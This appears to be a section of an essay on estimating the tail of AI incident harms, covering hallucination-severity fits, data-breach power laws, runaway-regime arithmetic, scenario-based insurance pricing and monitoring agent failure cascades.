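The closest thing to a severity fit uses the errors of individual models. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 openly available language models. Other models scored every answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). Wang treated the score like earthquake magnitude, so a slope of 1 means errors become ten times rarer with each extra point. The slopes ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25.

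A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 of the 21 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, a plain exponential for four and a pure power law for none. But the scale ends at 4, so the data can't show what happens in the far tail.

Wang also tested whether mild errors predict severe ones. For each model, he fitted the curve to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many answers to hard questions would score 3 or more. The prediction was too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four.

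Dragon kings probably don't explain this failure, although they could cause one like it. The average slope was nearly the same for easy and hard questions (0.92 and 0.96), but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, so the extrapolation failed because the conditions had changed.

Human raters did find that severe errors differed in kind. They classed 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact and none as fabrications. In the most severe group, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. Some of this apparent evidence for a second mechanism follows from the scoring rules, which reserve the top scores for fabrication. The scores are also sensitive to the choice of scale. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

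Developers must extrapolate much further before they release a model, because they might test thousands of prompts while users will send billions. Jones and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to forecast rare language-model behaviours from small samples. Such forecasts assume that the tail observed in testing continues at the larger scale. If a new mechanism appears only when thousands of copies of the model can exchange messages, testing prompts separately won't reveal it, and fitting the tail more carefully won't add it to the forecast.

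### Data breaches as a substitute

Records of stolen personal data are a better model for AI incident records because they count people affected. Maillart and Sornette found an α of about 0.7 for breaches with more than 70,000 victims, in a graph that Sornette reproduces. This exponent hardly changed as the record grew from breaches before 2003 to all breaches up to December 2007.

At that exponent, one in 25 of these breaches would have more than 7 million victims, and the largest would have a 20% chance of being at least ten times the size of the second largest. Sornette lists the breaches as an example of an ordinary power law. If harm from AI has a similar tail, one enormous incident would need no explanation beyond the power law.

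AI failures could still behave differently from data breaches. A breach can affect only the people in the stolen database, but a flaw in a popular model could affect many organizations at once. Counting victims also gives a leaked email address the same weight as an emptied bank account.

If someone did collect measured losses from AI incidents, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) describes a suitable way to test the null model, which it applies to cyber losses:

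1. Fit a power law and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data.
2. Draw many artificial samples from the fitted power law, refit each one and measure its gap.
3. Treat the power law as plausible if more than 10% of the artificial samples have a larger gap than the real data.
4. Compare its fit with those of a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff.

Only then would it make sense to ask whether the largest incidents lie beyond the curve.

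### What a clean record would prove

Suppose that we had such data and that ordinary incidents followed a power law with α = 1.2 and $u = 1$. The probability that an incident exceeds 1,000 would be $1000^{-1.2}$, or about 0.00025. Now suppose that 1% of incidents enter a runaway regime and always end up above 1,000. The probability becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.00025 + 0.01 \approx 0.0102,$$

which is about 41 times higher. Yet the chance that 100 incidents include no runaway event is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The table shows how quickly the problem gets worse for rarer runaways. Its last column gives the number of incidents after which a record without any runaway event would have less than a 5% chance.

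| Share of incidents that run away | Probability of exceeding 1,000, relative to the ordinary tail | Chance of no runaway event in 100 incidents | Clean incidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 times | 37% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 5 times | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.4 times | 99% | About 30,000 |

Even if all 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker had measured sizes and none had run away, a runaway share of 0.2% would still be possible. That share would make events above 1,000 about nine times as likely as the ordinary tail implies.

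A record with no extreme incidents is some evidence against a runaway regime. If an analyst initially considers the ordinary tail and the 1% runaway regime equally likely, 100 incidents with none above 1,000 should lower the probability of the runaway regime from 50% to 27%. If at least one of the 100 exceeds 1,000, the probability should instead rise to 96%.

That last figure depends on knowing α. If α were 0.7, as for data breaches, 100 ordinary incidents would have a 55% chance of including one above 1,000, and seeing one should raise the analyst's probability only from 50% to 60%. An analyst who has to estimate α from the same record needs a very large gap, such as the 26-fold gap in the earlier 20-event example.

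The number of relevant incidents may also be much smaller than the number recorded. If a runaway requires many interacting agents, a decade of incidents involving chatbots and driverless cars is nearly irrelevant. Atherton put 11 of the 148 new incidents in a group for agentic systems and AI-assisted cyberattacks. If 11 relevant incidents had all stayed small, the chance of a runaway could still be as high as 24% per incident.

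### Estimating risks without a frequency

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate extreme AI risks that doesn't depend on such a record. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events considers only the first group. The proposed procedure is meant to help people imagine catastrophes in the third group and then quantify them.

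One team writes detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost, and decision-makers combine the estimates. The groups repeat the process as they learn more. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, presumably so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how probable it is.

The model for this is a 2024 exercise in the American terrorism-insurance programme. Insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb containing radioactive caesium, set off at a particular street corner in Atlanta with the wind from the southwest. They didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, which are much harder to supply.

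Their mathematical framework starts from a standard insurance model. If $N(t)$ events happen by time $t$ and the losses are $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i.$$

The expected annual loss is the average number of events per year, $\lambda$, times the average loss per event. Suppose that known types of AI incident cost an insurer $10 million a year, and someone then describes a plausible failure that would cost $20 billion. If the underwriters give it a chance of 1 in 200 per year, the expected annual loss rises to $110 million. If they give it 1 in 2,000, the expected loss rises to only $20 million. An estimate from past events alone would stay at $10 million, which amounts to giving the scenario a probability of zero.

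Carpenter and colleagues argue that detailed scenarios can reduce overreaction as well as complacency. Vague fears are hard to dismiss, but spelling out each step of a scenario may reveal an implausible one. This is a good point, though detail can also mislead. A radioactive bomb on that corner on a given Tuesday is far less likely than one somewhere in the country, yet it may feel more believable. Underwriters would have to price the whole class of similar events and avoid counting the same class twice.

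In their model, the procedure gives better estimates than relying on past events, under assumptions they consider reasonable about the cost of producing and evaluating scenarios. This result doesn't show how accurate real underwriters would be. For the rarest catastrophes, nobody could check the probabilities in time to correct them.

### Adding a second regime, testing scenarios and monitoring

An insurer or regulator can allow for dragon kings by adding a second regime to the loss distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) does this with a mixture model, like the one used to detect clusters of outliers. For an AI warehouse robot, the ordinary part could come from data on older machines, while experts choose the small probability ε of an extreme failure. In the worked example, risk increases 41 times when ε is 1% and 5 times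 when ε is 0.1%. The result therefore depends mostly on the experts' guess, but they have to state that guess openly. Someone who fits a single tail assumes that ε is zero, often without realizing it.

Stress scenarios can be useful without a value for ε, because a company assumes that a particular disaster has happened and checks whether it could survive. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on subscription software, suggests three disasters that could affect many customers at once: a model gets worse after an update, an attack spreads from tool to tool, or one flaw triggers claims under every contract. There are too few past losses to estimate how strongly such claims are correlated, so the paper proposes using cloud outages and other software failures as a guide. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also takes examples of loss sizes from related fields, up to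 a billion-dollar disruption of payment systems, but does not use them to estimate how often AI agents will cause such losses.

Insurers can also run the AI system through simulated deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends this partly because AI changes so fast that tables of past losses would soon be out of date. If a system doesn't leak customer data even under sustained attack, its owner is less likely to suffer that kind of loss. But testing one system at a time can't reveal a failure that occurs only when thousands of systems interact.

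Monitoring for coupling addresses that gap. Suppose each failing system causes $n$ others to fail on average. By the same arithmetic as for trades that trigger further trades, if the average cascade grows from two systems to ten, $n$ has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, close to the critical level of 1. This change could be visible even if every recorded incident was small and did little damage. To detect it, investigators would need to record how many systems each incident reached, whether one failure caused another, and what stopped the spread. The AI Incident Database has little of this information, and operators would have to supply much of it from private logs.

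Of these responses, only monitoring could produce new evidence of a runaway mechanism. But it can also miss one, because a network with a hidden surplus looks quiet until a large cascade starts, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. A company that has to choose where to begin should probably start with stress scenarios, because it can use them to limit how many agents share a network or a password without knowing $n$.
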